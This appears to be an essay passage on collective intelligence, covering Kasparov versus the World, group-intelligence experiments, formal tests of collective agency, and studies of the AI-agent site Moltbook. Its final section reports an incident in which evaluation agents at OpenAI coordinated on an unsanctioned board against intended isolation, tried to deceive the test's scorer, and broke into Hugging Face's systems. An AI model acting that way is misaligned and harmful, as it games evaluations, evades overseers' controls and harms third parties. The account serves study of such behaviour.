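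All these casual voters did less harm than one might expect. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* reports that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves, but bad votes tend to scatter. A commenter on the essay imagined a position with about 30 possible moves, in which half the voters choose at random and the rest divide between two sensible moves. If they divide evenly, each sensible move gets more than 25 per cent of the vote and each of the others less than 2 per cent. Scattering protects a team from absurd moves, but it doesn't help the team choose between two sensible ones, which is the harder problem against Kasparov.

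### How the team became coordinated

Voting over the Internet had produced poor chess before. In 1996 the grandmaster Anatoly Karpov easily beat an earlier world team. Nielsen attributes the improvement in 1999 to much better coordination.

Krush was responsible for a lot of it. Most of the experts ignored the bulletin board, but Krush read it, argued with its members and corresponded with stronger players. She also maintained a public "analysis tree", a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. Once someone found a flaw in a line of play, others could see it there and didn't have to find it again.

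At move 10, Krush proposed a queen move that attacked two of Kasparov's pawns at once and that nobody had played in a recorded game. She had found it on an old pocket chess set, shown it to two grandmaster trainers, posted it on the bulletin board and e-mailed it to Pähtz. It won with 53 per cent of the vote, and Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess". From then until move 50, the World played Krush's recommendation every time, even at moves 18 and 26, when the other three coaches agreed on a different move. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a world championship title during the game, had suggested the move she recommended at move 18. A bulletin-board member known as Yasha had suggested the one at move 26, which won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14.

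The team therefore had what connections alone don't provide. The rules of chess gave it an objective, and Microsoft's voting rule turned thousands of preferences into one move. Kasparov's replies gave it feedback. It also got warnings before it moved, because members tried to refute one another's ideas and checked them with chess programs. Voters assigned credit more crudely, by giving Krush's advice more weight as it proved good. One participant recalled in a comment on Nielsen's essay that he had stopped following the other coaches by move 18. The analysis tree served as an integrated memory, since a new entry could change how thousands of people voted the next day.

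Marko and Haworth complain that Microsoft gave the game no published rules of play, no official moderator for the bulletin board, and no link between the board and the coaches and voters. Volunteers filled the gaps by writing software for browsing the board, running a trial vote before the real one, and picking out the most useful posts.

### The disputed moves

After move 50 only seven pieces remained, and a draw seemed achievable. The chess programs of 1999 were bad at this kind of position, and the team's coordination began to fail at about the same time.

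| Move | Krush's recommendation | What won the vote | What exhaustive computer analysis later showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | King to a1 | Pawn to b5, by 39% to 34% | Both draw |
| 52 | King to c1 | King to b2, with 42% | Both draw |
| 54 | Pawn to b4 | The same move | It loses, and two other moves would have drawn |
| 58 | Queen to f5 | Queen to e4, by 49% to 44% | Both lose |

After move 51, somebody using the name Jose Unodos claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. At move 53, Martin Sims, a New Zealander, voted to give away the queen so many times that the move got 5 per cent of the vote. After the game, Microsoft still maintained that cheating had been significant only at move 59.

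At move 52, two coaches and King, who was supposed to be neutral, opposed Krush's choice. At move 58, an e-mail problem delayed Krush's recommendation until voting was well under way. According to Bean's *Chess Dispute*, Microsoft had also changed the rules by then so that only Windows users could vote. Angry members responded at move 59 by voting to give away the queen, which Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) called "chess suicide". Microsoft threw out that vote because of ballot stuffing. The World resigned on 22 October, when Kasparov announced a forced checkmate after his 62nd move.

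The losing mistake was move 54. Krush and others on the bulletin board, the best-informed part of the crowd, had recommended it, and voters who had learned to trust Krush followed. Bacrot had suggested a move that would have drawn. Many members blamed the disputed votes for the defeat, and Marko and Haworth thought that move 52 had probably been the crucial weakening, but the position was still a draw after move 52 and already lost before move 58. This is Minsky's credit-assignment problem again, since strong players who had studied the game for months could not tell which move had lost it until a computer worked through the possible continuations.

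### Was the crowd superhuman?

Nielsen argues that the World Team was stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. Kasparov said he put more effort into this game than into any other. He could read the team's public discussion, and he had advisers and chess programs of his own.

A single game is weak evidence, though. In the chess rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent should score on average

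E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Krush 300 to 400 points below Kasparov, which gives an expected score of between 0.09 and 0.15. Holding a draw for so long was therefore much better than Krush would normally have managed alone. But the same commenter put Khalifman only about 150 points below Kasparov, for an expected score of 0.30. A player of that strength would draw with Kasparov fairly often, so one loss can't show that the team was better than Khalifman.

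The slow pace also helped, because it let weaker players look up openings and move the pieces around on a board instead of calculating in their heads. Under these conditions, the commenter would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters working together against Kasparov. To find out whether the crowd was better than its best member, someone would have had to give Khalifman the same time and computers and compare the results over many games.

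The commenter also thought that Kasparov's real opponent was Krush's group, and that the rest of the world just followed its advice. Nielsen replied that Krush had combined small contributions from many people. The two views are compatible. Most voters added almost nothing to the quality of the moves, but the network let a stranger like Yasha get an idea to Krush in time for the vote. That is a real gain in collective intelligence, but the team wasn't superhuman in Vinge's sense, since it could only play chess and lost to one man with a few helpers.

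### What experiments on groups have found

Experiments can give many groups the same tasks, which a single chess game cannot. In the best-known study, from 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on the parts of an intelligence test. The researchers called the underlying ability collective intelligence, or c. It predicted how well groups did on a harder task afterwards, such as playing checkers against a computer, better than the members' own intelligence did. Groups tended to have a higher c if their members were good at reading emotions and if no one dominated the conversation. (Phi correlated with a similar score in Engel and Malone's first study.)

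In the first of Woolley's two studies, which used five tasks, a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in scores. That sounds like more than it is. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor explains a share of

(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

Five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent, and a correlation of only about 0.29 between tasks is enough to give 43 per cent. A group's score on one task therefore modestly predicted its score on another.

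Critics have questioned even this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and argued that a general factor explained little of the variation on most tasks. They also showed by simulation that a few groups that weren't trying could make it look as if a general factor existed. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three smaller studies in which members' individual intelligence accounted for most of the differences between groups.

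In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies of more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a single factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. With that many groups, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the team included Woolley, this was not an independent test of the original finding.

Even if c is real, it would not fully support Vinge's idea, because it compares groups only with other groups. The group with the highest c in a study might still do worse than its best member would alone.

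Other experimenters have varied who can communicate with whom. In 2008 Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone asked groups of volunteers to search for the number that earned the most points. After each guess, people saw their own score and the guesses and scores of their neighbours in the network. In their review, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) explain that the best network depended on the problem. Densely connected groups did best when scores rose smoothly towards a single peak, because a good guess spread quickly. If there were several peaks, groups with longer paths between members did better because they did not all copy the first decent answer. This pattern does not always hold, since Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2012 that well-connected groups did better on a complicated task too.

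Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate correlations from scatter plots, and let some of them see how well others had done and choose whom to follow. In 2020 they reported that groups with both feedback and the freedom to choose could produce collective estimates more accurate than those of their best member. The network's links shifted towards people who had been right, much as the World Team's votes shifted towards Krush.

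### When a group is one agent

A group can be good at solving problems without having a goal as a group. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. The members do not all have to share beliefs or desires.

Majority voting doesn't reliably produce this. Suppose three chess players agree that they should push a pawn only if their king is safe and the pawn will arrive in time.

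| Player | Is the king safe? | Will the pawn arrive in time? | Push the pawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each player is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for pushing the pawn and then votes against pushing it. Similarly, a team that votes move by move can start one plan and switch to another halfway through. Krush's analysis helped prevent this by presenting each move as part of a longer plan.

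Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test that doesn't require looking for beliefs or desires. They start with a detailed model of the group, which includes what each member does and the policy by which each member chooses. They then ask whether a simpler model, in which the whole group is one goal-seeker, correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes. In simplified notation, the requirement is

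P_detailed(τ(V) after intervention y) = P_simple(V* after intervention ω(y))

V is everything that happens in the detailed model, and V* is everything that happens in the simple one. τ translates events in the detailed model into events in the simple one, and ω does the same for interventions. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω can translate.

In this framework, an agent is something whose policy is always the best one for a certain utility function, given the circumstances. By itself, this definition would count a stone as an agent, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in at least one case when something else changes.

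Their simplest example of a collective agent is a common type of learning program with two parts. The "critic" learns to predict the reward for each action, and the "actor" chooses the action with the highest prediction. The two parts together maximise the reward, though neither does so alone. If somebody changes which actions earn a reward, the critic's predictions change, and so do the actor's choices.

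Two agents may fail the test even if they have exactly the same goal. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. When both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep doing so indefinitely. (Watson's simulated agents got stuck in poor arrangements for the same reason.) A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so treating the players as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The players do count as one agent if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

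Nobody has applied the formal test to the World Team, but informally the team does fairly well. Each of Kasparov's moves changed the team's circumstances, and for most of the game one could predict its replies quite well by assuming that a single strong player was trying to hold the position. At move 59 this assumption failed because many voters wanted to protest instead.

### A thousand simulated voters

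Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their test on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = a q − b q² − d Q²

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, Q is the total from all five, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Polluting brings some benefit at first, but everyone suffers from the total. The researchers lowered each citizen's a by a different amount, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether each country responded like one person with a utility of the same form.

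They compared three voting rules. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) vote, citizens report their preferences, payments ensure that nobody gains by lying, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. In a median vote, the country adopts the middle of the citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides.

A country of three people shows the difference. Suppose we ignore the total Q, b is 1 for everyone, and a is 2, 4 and 12 for the three citizens. Each citizen's preferred level is a/2, so they want 1, 2 and 6. Then a tax reduces the last citizen's a from 12 to 6, and that citizen now wants 3.

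| Voting rule | Pollution before the tax | Pollution after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

Under VCG, the total utility before the tax is 18q − 3q², the same as a single citizen with a = 18 and b = 3 would have.

For the full simulation, the researchers fitted the country-level model to 1,000 sets of changed preferences and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline was to predict that the changes would have no effect.

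| Voting rule | Average error, one agent per country | Average error, baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was bound to be good, since adding up the citizens' utilities always gives a utility of the same form. The small error comes from estimating the numbers. The median result is more informative because no such formula guarantees it. The random dictator does poorly because each draw gives the country a new goal, so no single stable goal describes it. The country still has a goal after each draw, when it behaves exactly like one agent, its dictator.

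The test was rather lenient in one respect. The researchers used a neural network to translate the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences into one number for each country, representing the change in its goals. With the right five numbers, the country-level model can reproduce any five levels of pollution. A low error therefore shows that the countries' responses were predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the countries were pursuing goals. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation only as a proof of concept. Even a perfect score would have revealed five agents with conflicting interests, not one agent made of 1,000 people.

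### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, in their Proposition 16, that parts with fixed policies, which never respond to changes elsewhere, cannot form a non-trivial agent if two further conditions hold. This is true however many parts there are.

A part with a fixed policy can still react to its surroundings. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. But if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold, whereas an agent that wanted a warm room would stop.

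Because the parts' policies are the same in all circumstances, the parts always respond to a given input in the same way. The group's behaviour is only a summary of theirs, so the group does too. Its policy therefore never changes, whereas a non-trivial agent's policy must change at least once.

The simple model must meet two further conditions. First, it must be faithful to the detailed model, and every change one can make in it must correspond to some possible change in the detailed one. Second, it must not lose information about the inputs to the group's decision, because otherwise a fixed policy could look like a changing one. For example, someone who recorded the time of day but not the temperature would see a thermostat run the heater every morning in winter and never in summer, and might conclude that its policy had changed.

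This strengthens the objection that complexity is not agency, because the proposition doesn't depend on the number of parts or connections. If its conditions hold, a billion routers that never change their rules in response to results are no closer to being a non-trivial agent than a billion thermostats.

People do not have fixed policies. If Microsoft had announced halfway through the game that the side which got checkmated would win, the World Team would have started trying to get checkmated as soon as its members heard. Proposition 16 therefore doesn't rule out that Vinge's network, taken together with its users, is an agent, but it doesn't show that it is one either. People can each adapt to their circumstances without pursuing anything together, as shoppers in a busy street do.

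The proposition may not apply to machines that learn either, because of the condition about lost information. A neuron presumably always obeys the same physical laws, so at that level of detail a brain also consists of parts with fixed policies. But those laws act on connections that past experience has altered, and when we describe a person as an agent we leave out nearly all of that history. The same is true of a learning program whose update rule never changes. A network without people could therefore be an agent if its parts recorded how their earlier actions turned out and that record affected what they did next.

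## Moltbook, a site of AI agents with no common task

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a social network for AI agents. In commercial use, an AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it with little supervision. As on Reddit, the agents post in communities organized by topic, comment on one another's posts, and vote them up or down.

Turing's units could only compute NAND and routers mostly pass on packets, so a defender of Vinge could say that those networks failed because their parts were too simple. Moltbook's members can write essays and solve mathematics problems. They can also see the votes and replies their earlier posts received, and the archive of old posts could serve as a shared memory. But they have no common task like the game Microsoft gave the World Team to win.

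### What an agent does there

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) provides most of what is known about the agents' routine. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays running on the owner's computer. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and the agent works through it. The agent checks the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next time. It earns nothing for this and is only urged, in the file, to "be the friend who shows up".

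Owners also give their agents instructions that outsiders can't see. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) therefore warns that outsiders can't tell from the public record how far the agents act on their own decisions, or whether they have stable individual goals. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), six owners passed a standard set of questions to their agents. One agent replied that Moltbook was for "things I can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop". Another described itself as its user's agent, "not an independent voice". These answers are weak evidence about motives, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for posting whether or not that reason influenced the post.

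### How many agents there were

Published counts of registered agents range from about 1.5 million to 2.6 million, but most of these accounts never posted or commented. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found 174,458 accounts that had done so in public data for January to March, about one in nine of the 1.6 million then registered. The total hardly grew afterwards. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 up to 6 October. The number of accounts active each week had peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch and then fallen by more than 90%.

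De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Lu and colleagues also looked for coordinated accounts, using four warning signs: an extreme number of posts, posts less than a second apart, near-identical text, and many accounts posting in one thread within seconds. They found at least one sign in 66.1 per cent of the active accounts, two or more in 37.0 per cent, and three or more in under 0.1 per cent. The first figure probably overstates coordination, because the most common sign was rapid posting, which shows that a script was posting but not that several accounts were working together.

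Of 149,574 agent profiles, 35.2 per cent had a verified identity on the social network X. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of human operators. But registering an agent required a person to vouch for it with a post on X, so the identity shows who owned the agent, not who wrote its posts.

### The Superminds Test

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the site's abilities. The researchers created accounts that looked like ordinary members, used them to post problems with known answers, and watched what the other agents did. They used three kinds of problem, from very hard to trivial, so that the easier ones could help explain any failure on the hardest.

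| Problem | Posts | Posts that no other agent answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam question | 2,158 | 2,123 | 3 threads reached the right answer |
| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 93 | 11 of 12 attempts right |
| Continue a count | 50 | 35 | 6 of 17 replies right |

The hard questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection that experts wrote to be too difficult for the AI systems of the time. Discussion threads reached the right answer 0.14 per cent of the time. Two leading models of early 2026 scored higher working alone, with GPT-5.2 getting 7.0 per cent right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 getting 15.7 per cent. Nearly all of this gap arose because 98.4 per cent of the posts got no comment.

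On the 35 questions that did get comments, the threads got 3 right (8.6 per cent), while the two models got 5 (14.3 per cent) and 7 (20.0 per cent). Differences this small could easily be chance. When Li and colleagues ran the same models on these questions again for another part of the study, GPT-5.2 got only 3 right, the same as the threads, and Claude got 6. The researchers had also switched off both models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. The 35 threads are too few to show that discussion made the agents worse, but they give no sign that it made them better. On 4 of the questions some comment contained the right answer, so in at least one thread an agent answered correctly but the discussion as a whole did not.

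Most commenters did not attempt the problem. Li and colleagues used a language model to grade 111 comments, and it classed 76.5 per cent as superficial or irrelevant. These often expressed only praise or general interest. Four comments contained correct reasoning, and six made a reasonable start.

Li and colleagues tested whether unsuccessful discussions still contained useful hints. They removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models along with the questions. In one case, GPT-5.1 had answered "ellipsoid" to a question about the image of a sphere, but chose the correct option, "none of the above", after reading a comment about how squaring the coordinates distorts shapes. Across all 315 attempts, three models gained seven correct answers in total, five lost ten in total, and one stayed the same, so the comments were about as likely to mislead as to help.

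In the arithmetic problems, the post asked a question such as how many points Ara had scored in basketball. Three comments from the researchers' other accounts supplied the facts: four years on the team, 40 games a year and 21 points a game. An agent had to read all three to get 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. Agents that tried nearly always succeeded, but they tried on only a few of the posts. This is good evidence that the agents could combine information from several sources, but not that they had collective intelligence, because a single agent that read the thread could do the whole calculation.

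The counting posts gave a starting number and asked each agent to reply with the next one. Of the 17 replies, ten were off-topic or spam and one was in the wrong format. A model that can attempt graduate-level mathematics can add one to a number, so the agents that replied with something else were not really taking part in the game.

### Votes that changed nothing

Moltbook's votes look like a training signal. If agents wrote more of what other agents liked, the site could at least get better at pleasing its members. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents did this, using posts from the site's first twelve days. All three also worked on the Superminds Test.

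They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together. Then they divided each agent's history into batches of ten posts. In each batch they found the average position of the three posts with the most approval, "top", and of the three with the least, "bottom". If d is the distance between two positions, "now" the average of the current batch and "next" the average of the following one, their measure of learning is

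Net Progress = [d(next, bottom) − d(now, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(now, top)]

Suppose an agent's posts on philosophy do well and its posts on cryptocurrency do badly, and it then writes more philosophy. Its distance from the unpopular posts might rise from 0.30 to 0.34, while its distance from the popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Net Progress would be 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. An agent that ignored the votes would score about zero on average.

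The real scores clustered around zero. They looked almost the same after the researchers randomly shuffled the votes within each batch, which destroys any connection between a post and its reception. A second measure compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than to a random post from the same day.

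The average could be near zero even if a few agents did learn, and twelve days is a short time. But there was also no obvious way for the votes to have an effect, because votes on Moltbook don't alter the connection strengths inside a language model. An agent could respond to them only by reading them, remembering them and deciding to write differently. Accounts differ on how much the agents remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no lasting memory between visits, whereas the Superminds Test describes a memory module.

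The agents as a group don't seem to have used the site's archive as a memory either. In the same study, Li and colleagues put up 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, and only five got replies that named particular members or posts. The recommendations were valid in only one of those five cases, and even there they did not agree with one another.

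Later studies found little change. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) used data up to 31 July to compare Moltbook with Reddit in 2008. It covered six months of each site, starting at about the time users could first create their own communities. Moltbook had more than five times as many comments, but fewer accounts wrote them (45,507 against 50,448). Each commenting account averaged about 390 comments, compared with 62 on Reddit. Exchanges in which both sides replied were much rarer on Moltbook. Its communities also strayed further from the topics in their names, and the gap widened over time.

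De Marzo and colleagues found that larger discussions were wider but hardly deeper. The longest chain of replies grew roughly as n^0.1, where n is the number of comments, so a discussion with ten times as many comments had a longest chain only about a quarter longer. They also found that, as on human sites, a few posts got most of the attention, and a post's rate of new comments was roughly inversely proportional to its age. Nobody programmed these patterns, so they are emergent in the weak sense, but a site could have all of them without being able to do even a simple task such as counting to ten.

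### Is the shape of the network to blame?

Lu and colleagues think the agents fail to achieve anything together because of the site's topology, in which a few very active "hubs" dominate the discussions. They think improving the individual models would not help.

They treat each thread as a group consisting of its author and everyone who comments within an hour. For a group of k members, let d_i be the number of groups that member i belongs to across the whole site and d̄ the average of these numbers. The group's equality score is then

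1 − Σ |d_i − d_j| / (k(k − 1) d̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs of members. If everyone belongs to ten groups, the score is 1. If one member of a group of five belongs to 100 groups and the other four belong only to this one, it is about 0.05. Moltbook's average was 0.413. For 403 people at a conference, who wore sensors that recorded who was standing near whom, the average was 0.691. Reddit came in between at 0.524, and it is the fairer comparison because it is also a discussion site.

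The score doesn't measure how a group talks. A long exchange between one busy agent and four newcomers would score badly. Five equally busy agents that each left one comment and never came back would score 1. Lu and colleagues compare their finding with Woolley's discovery that human groups do better when nobody dominates the conversation, but only Woolley's measure concerned turns within a conversation.

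The evidence about the hubs is also mixed. Lu and colleagues describe them as agents whose posts attract spectators, but the socialization study found no agents that stayed influential from one day to the next during the first twelve days. The most commented-on agent received 4,462 comments in that period, whereas the most active commenter wrote 166,624, about one every six seconds. The two most active commenters wrote about 18 per cent of all comments on the site. At that stage, the biggest hubs seem to have been accounts that commented heavily on other agents' posts rather than agents whose own posts drew an audience.

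Lu and colleagues' data may also be incomplete. They report that 93.5 per cent of 2.36 million posts got no reply, which leaves about 154,000 that did. But the socialization study had already counted nearly 235,000 posts with comments by 8 February. Unless the two studies define a reply differently, Lu and colleagues' dataset is missing many conversations, which could have distorted the network they measured.

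To link topology with collective behaviour, they combine the equality score with other measures:

Φ = c (1 + 2J) (1 + CV²) × equality score

Here c measures how often three agents linked in pairs also form a group, J measures how much linked agents' contacts overlap, and CV measures how unequally agents take part across the site. Moltbook's Φ is 0.65 and the conference's is 1.25. Lu and colleagues calculate that giving Moltbook the conference's equality score would raise its Φ to 1.09, but that follows from the multiplication and isn't evidence that anything on the site would change. Φ also rises as participation across the site becomes more unequal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hubs are the obstacle.

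### What the simulations found

Lu and colleagues also ran 1,040 simulations of 100 simple agents, in which a norm, such as a habit or convention, could spread from a few initial adopters. The agents met either in pairs or in larger groups for 500 rounds. These are the results when 5 per cent of agents started with the norm.

| How agents met | Average share with the norm at the end |
|---|---|
| In pairs | 90.8% |
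| In pairs, if both were willing | 91.6% |
| In groups of three | 1.6% |
| In groups of five | 0.3% |

Pairs, the simplest kind of connection, spread the norm to nearly everyone, while groups of three almost extinguished it. This is a problem for the theory that Moltbook failed because it lacked proper groups. Groups of three did succeed when more agents started with the norm. When 15 per cent started with it, it reached 96.6 per cent of agents, and when 10 per cent did, it either spread to nearly everyone or died out. Lu and colleagues emphasise this sudden jump, which they regard as the mark of truly collective behaviour. But pairs are better at spreading a useful habit that few agents have at the start.

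Much of the difference comes from the rules for adopting the norm, which differed between conditions. An agent that met one adopter in a pair had a 5 per cent chance of taking up the norm. An agent in a group of three took it up only if both of the others had it. With 5 adopters among 100 agents, a randomly chosen partner is an adopter about one time in 20, but two randomly chosen companions are both adopters only about one time in 500. People may well need several examples before they adopt a risky or unfamiliar habit, but the researchers assumed this only for the groups. Neither kind of meeting contained a hub, so the simulations did not test whether hubs are harmful.

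Lu and colleagues ran a further experiment that did include hubs. They assigned agents running on 22 language models to discussions in pairs, in groups of three or five, or around one central agent. They tracked whether the agents adopted a norm of stating their confidence and giving reasons in numbered points. The equality scores depended on the arrangement and hardly at all on the model, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen who met whom. In identical conditions, adoption of the norm ranged from almost none of the agents running on GLM-5 to almost all of those running on GPT-5.4. The connections may have limited what could happen, but the choice of model clearly had a large effect on adoption.

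Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one site and measured the spread of a norm, not success at solving problems. They also say they can't tell whether the agents or Moltbook's design produced the pattern.

### Did the agents have any reason to reply?

A simpler explanation for the silence is that the agents had no reason to answer. An agent gained nothing by solving a stranger's arithmetic problem, and its owner probably didn't either. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads, so most would not have seen a good answer. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human sites.

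But the agents had no more reason to post than to reply, and they still posted millions of times. The instruction file seems to explain this better than motives do. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instructions to identify six changes during those 40 days. Firm rules, such as limits on how often an agent could post, had an immediate effect. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist that agents carried out at each visit. The researchers trace the biggest swings in activity to such changes. On 11 and 12 February, for example, new posts rose to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000.

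These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. But the pattern recurs often enough to be fairly convincing. It also suggests that the network's structure is partly a result of how the programs use the site. A program that checks the feed twice an hour, comments once and moves on will produce a network of one-way contacts even if it can hold a long conversation. Since comments were sometimes plentiful and sometimes scarce, the silence in the Superminds Test may partly depend on when the researchers posted their questions.

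If this reading is right, Moltbook is weak evidence of what AI agents could do together if they had a reason to. Agents in a security evaluation did coordinate in July 2026. But Moltbook is evidence against the popular claim that connection is enough. The checklist gave every agent the same procedure but no common objective, since an agent could complete every step whether the site was getting better or worse. Moltbook's operators could presumably have made the agents answer more questions by adding a line to the file, but then the operators would have supplied the missing purpose.

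### Agents that share a canvas

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes a small experiment that added such ingredients one at a time. It used the Poietic Generator, a shared picture that Auber devised in 1986. Each participant controls a square of 20 by 20 pixels and sees the whole picture, and nobody tells them what to draw. People often find a common pattern anyway. In a kindergarten class, one child drew a house, and within minutes the others had filled the picture with copies of it.

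When Auber gave the squares to 25 AI agents and asked them to do something together, each drew an elaborate design of its own and explained it at length, but the overall picture stayed incoherent. Auber thinks people converge because they can't keep a very complicated picture in mind, whereas a language model can describe any picture at any length, however disordered it is.

He then limited how long the agents' descriptions could be. An agent that could not describe the overall picture within the limit had to copy a neighbour. Simple common shapes soon spread, which is not very surprising given the instruction to copy.

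In the next version there was no word limit, but a separate agent scored the whole picture after each round and reported the score to the others. The score was

U = C_w − C_d

where C_w is how complicated the picture was to produce and C_d how complicated it is to describe. A recognisable cat scores well because it takes many pixels to draw but one word to describe. With this feedback, agents began to complete one another's drawings. Some added to an oval beside a cat-like shape until the scene looked like a cat drinking milk. Nobody had asked for a cat, but the agents now had a single standard for the whole picture and regular news of how well they were meeting it.

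Finally, Auber ranked the agents by how well they predicted the picture's development and showed everyone the ranking. Agents tended to follow the best predictors, whose lead then grew because a picture full of their imitators was easier for them to predict. The leaders changed whenever a new pattern took hold elsewhere. Auber concludes that a hierarchy can arise among equal agents without anyone planning it. He admits that showing the ranking may have helped create the hierarchy, although some agents had already attracted more imitators than others in the version with the word limit.

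Auber calls these experiments preliminary. The sessions lasted about an hour, with 9 to 25 agents, and he did not test the effect of an agent's position in the picture or the wording of its instructions. The agents that drew, scored and predicted all ran on the same language model, which may partly explain why they agreed.

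## The AI agents that acted together in July 2026

Auber's agents began to cooperate when he gave them a common score. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI cooperated for days, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their cooperation is the best evidence so far that connected programs can start acting together without anyone planning it.

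*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and actions. AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators warn that these readers may have exaggerated how well the agents being studied coordinated.

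### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which tens of thousands of agents each had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a code, known as a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place where others could read what it wrote, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

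The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read that the test's scorer also checks how an agent got its flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, which seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents.

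The whole effort was unnecessary. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so agents could have passed within hours by submitting the flags they already had.

### How the agents shared the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and those that accepted often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this agent.

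The agents were more loosely organized than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a boss described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Even the busiest coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nothing forced other agents to obey it. The attack on Hugging Face began with a different agent's discovery and had other coordinators.

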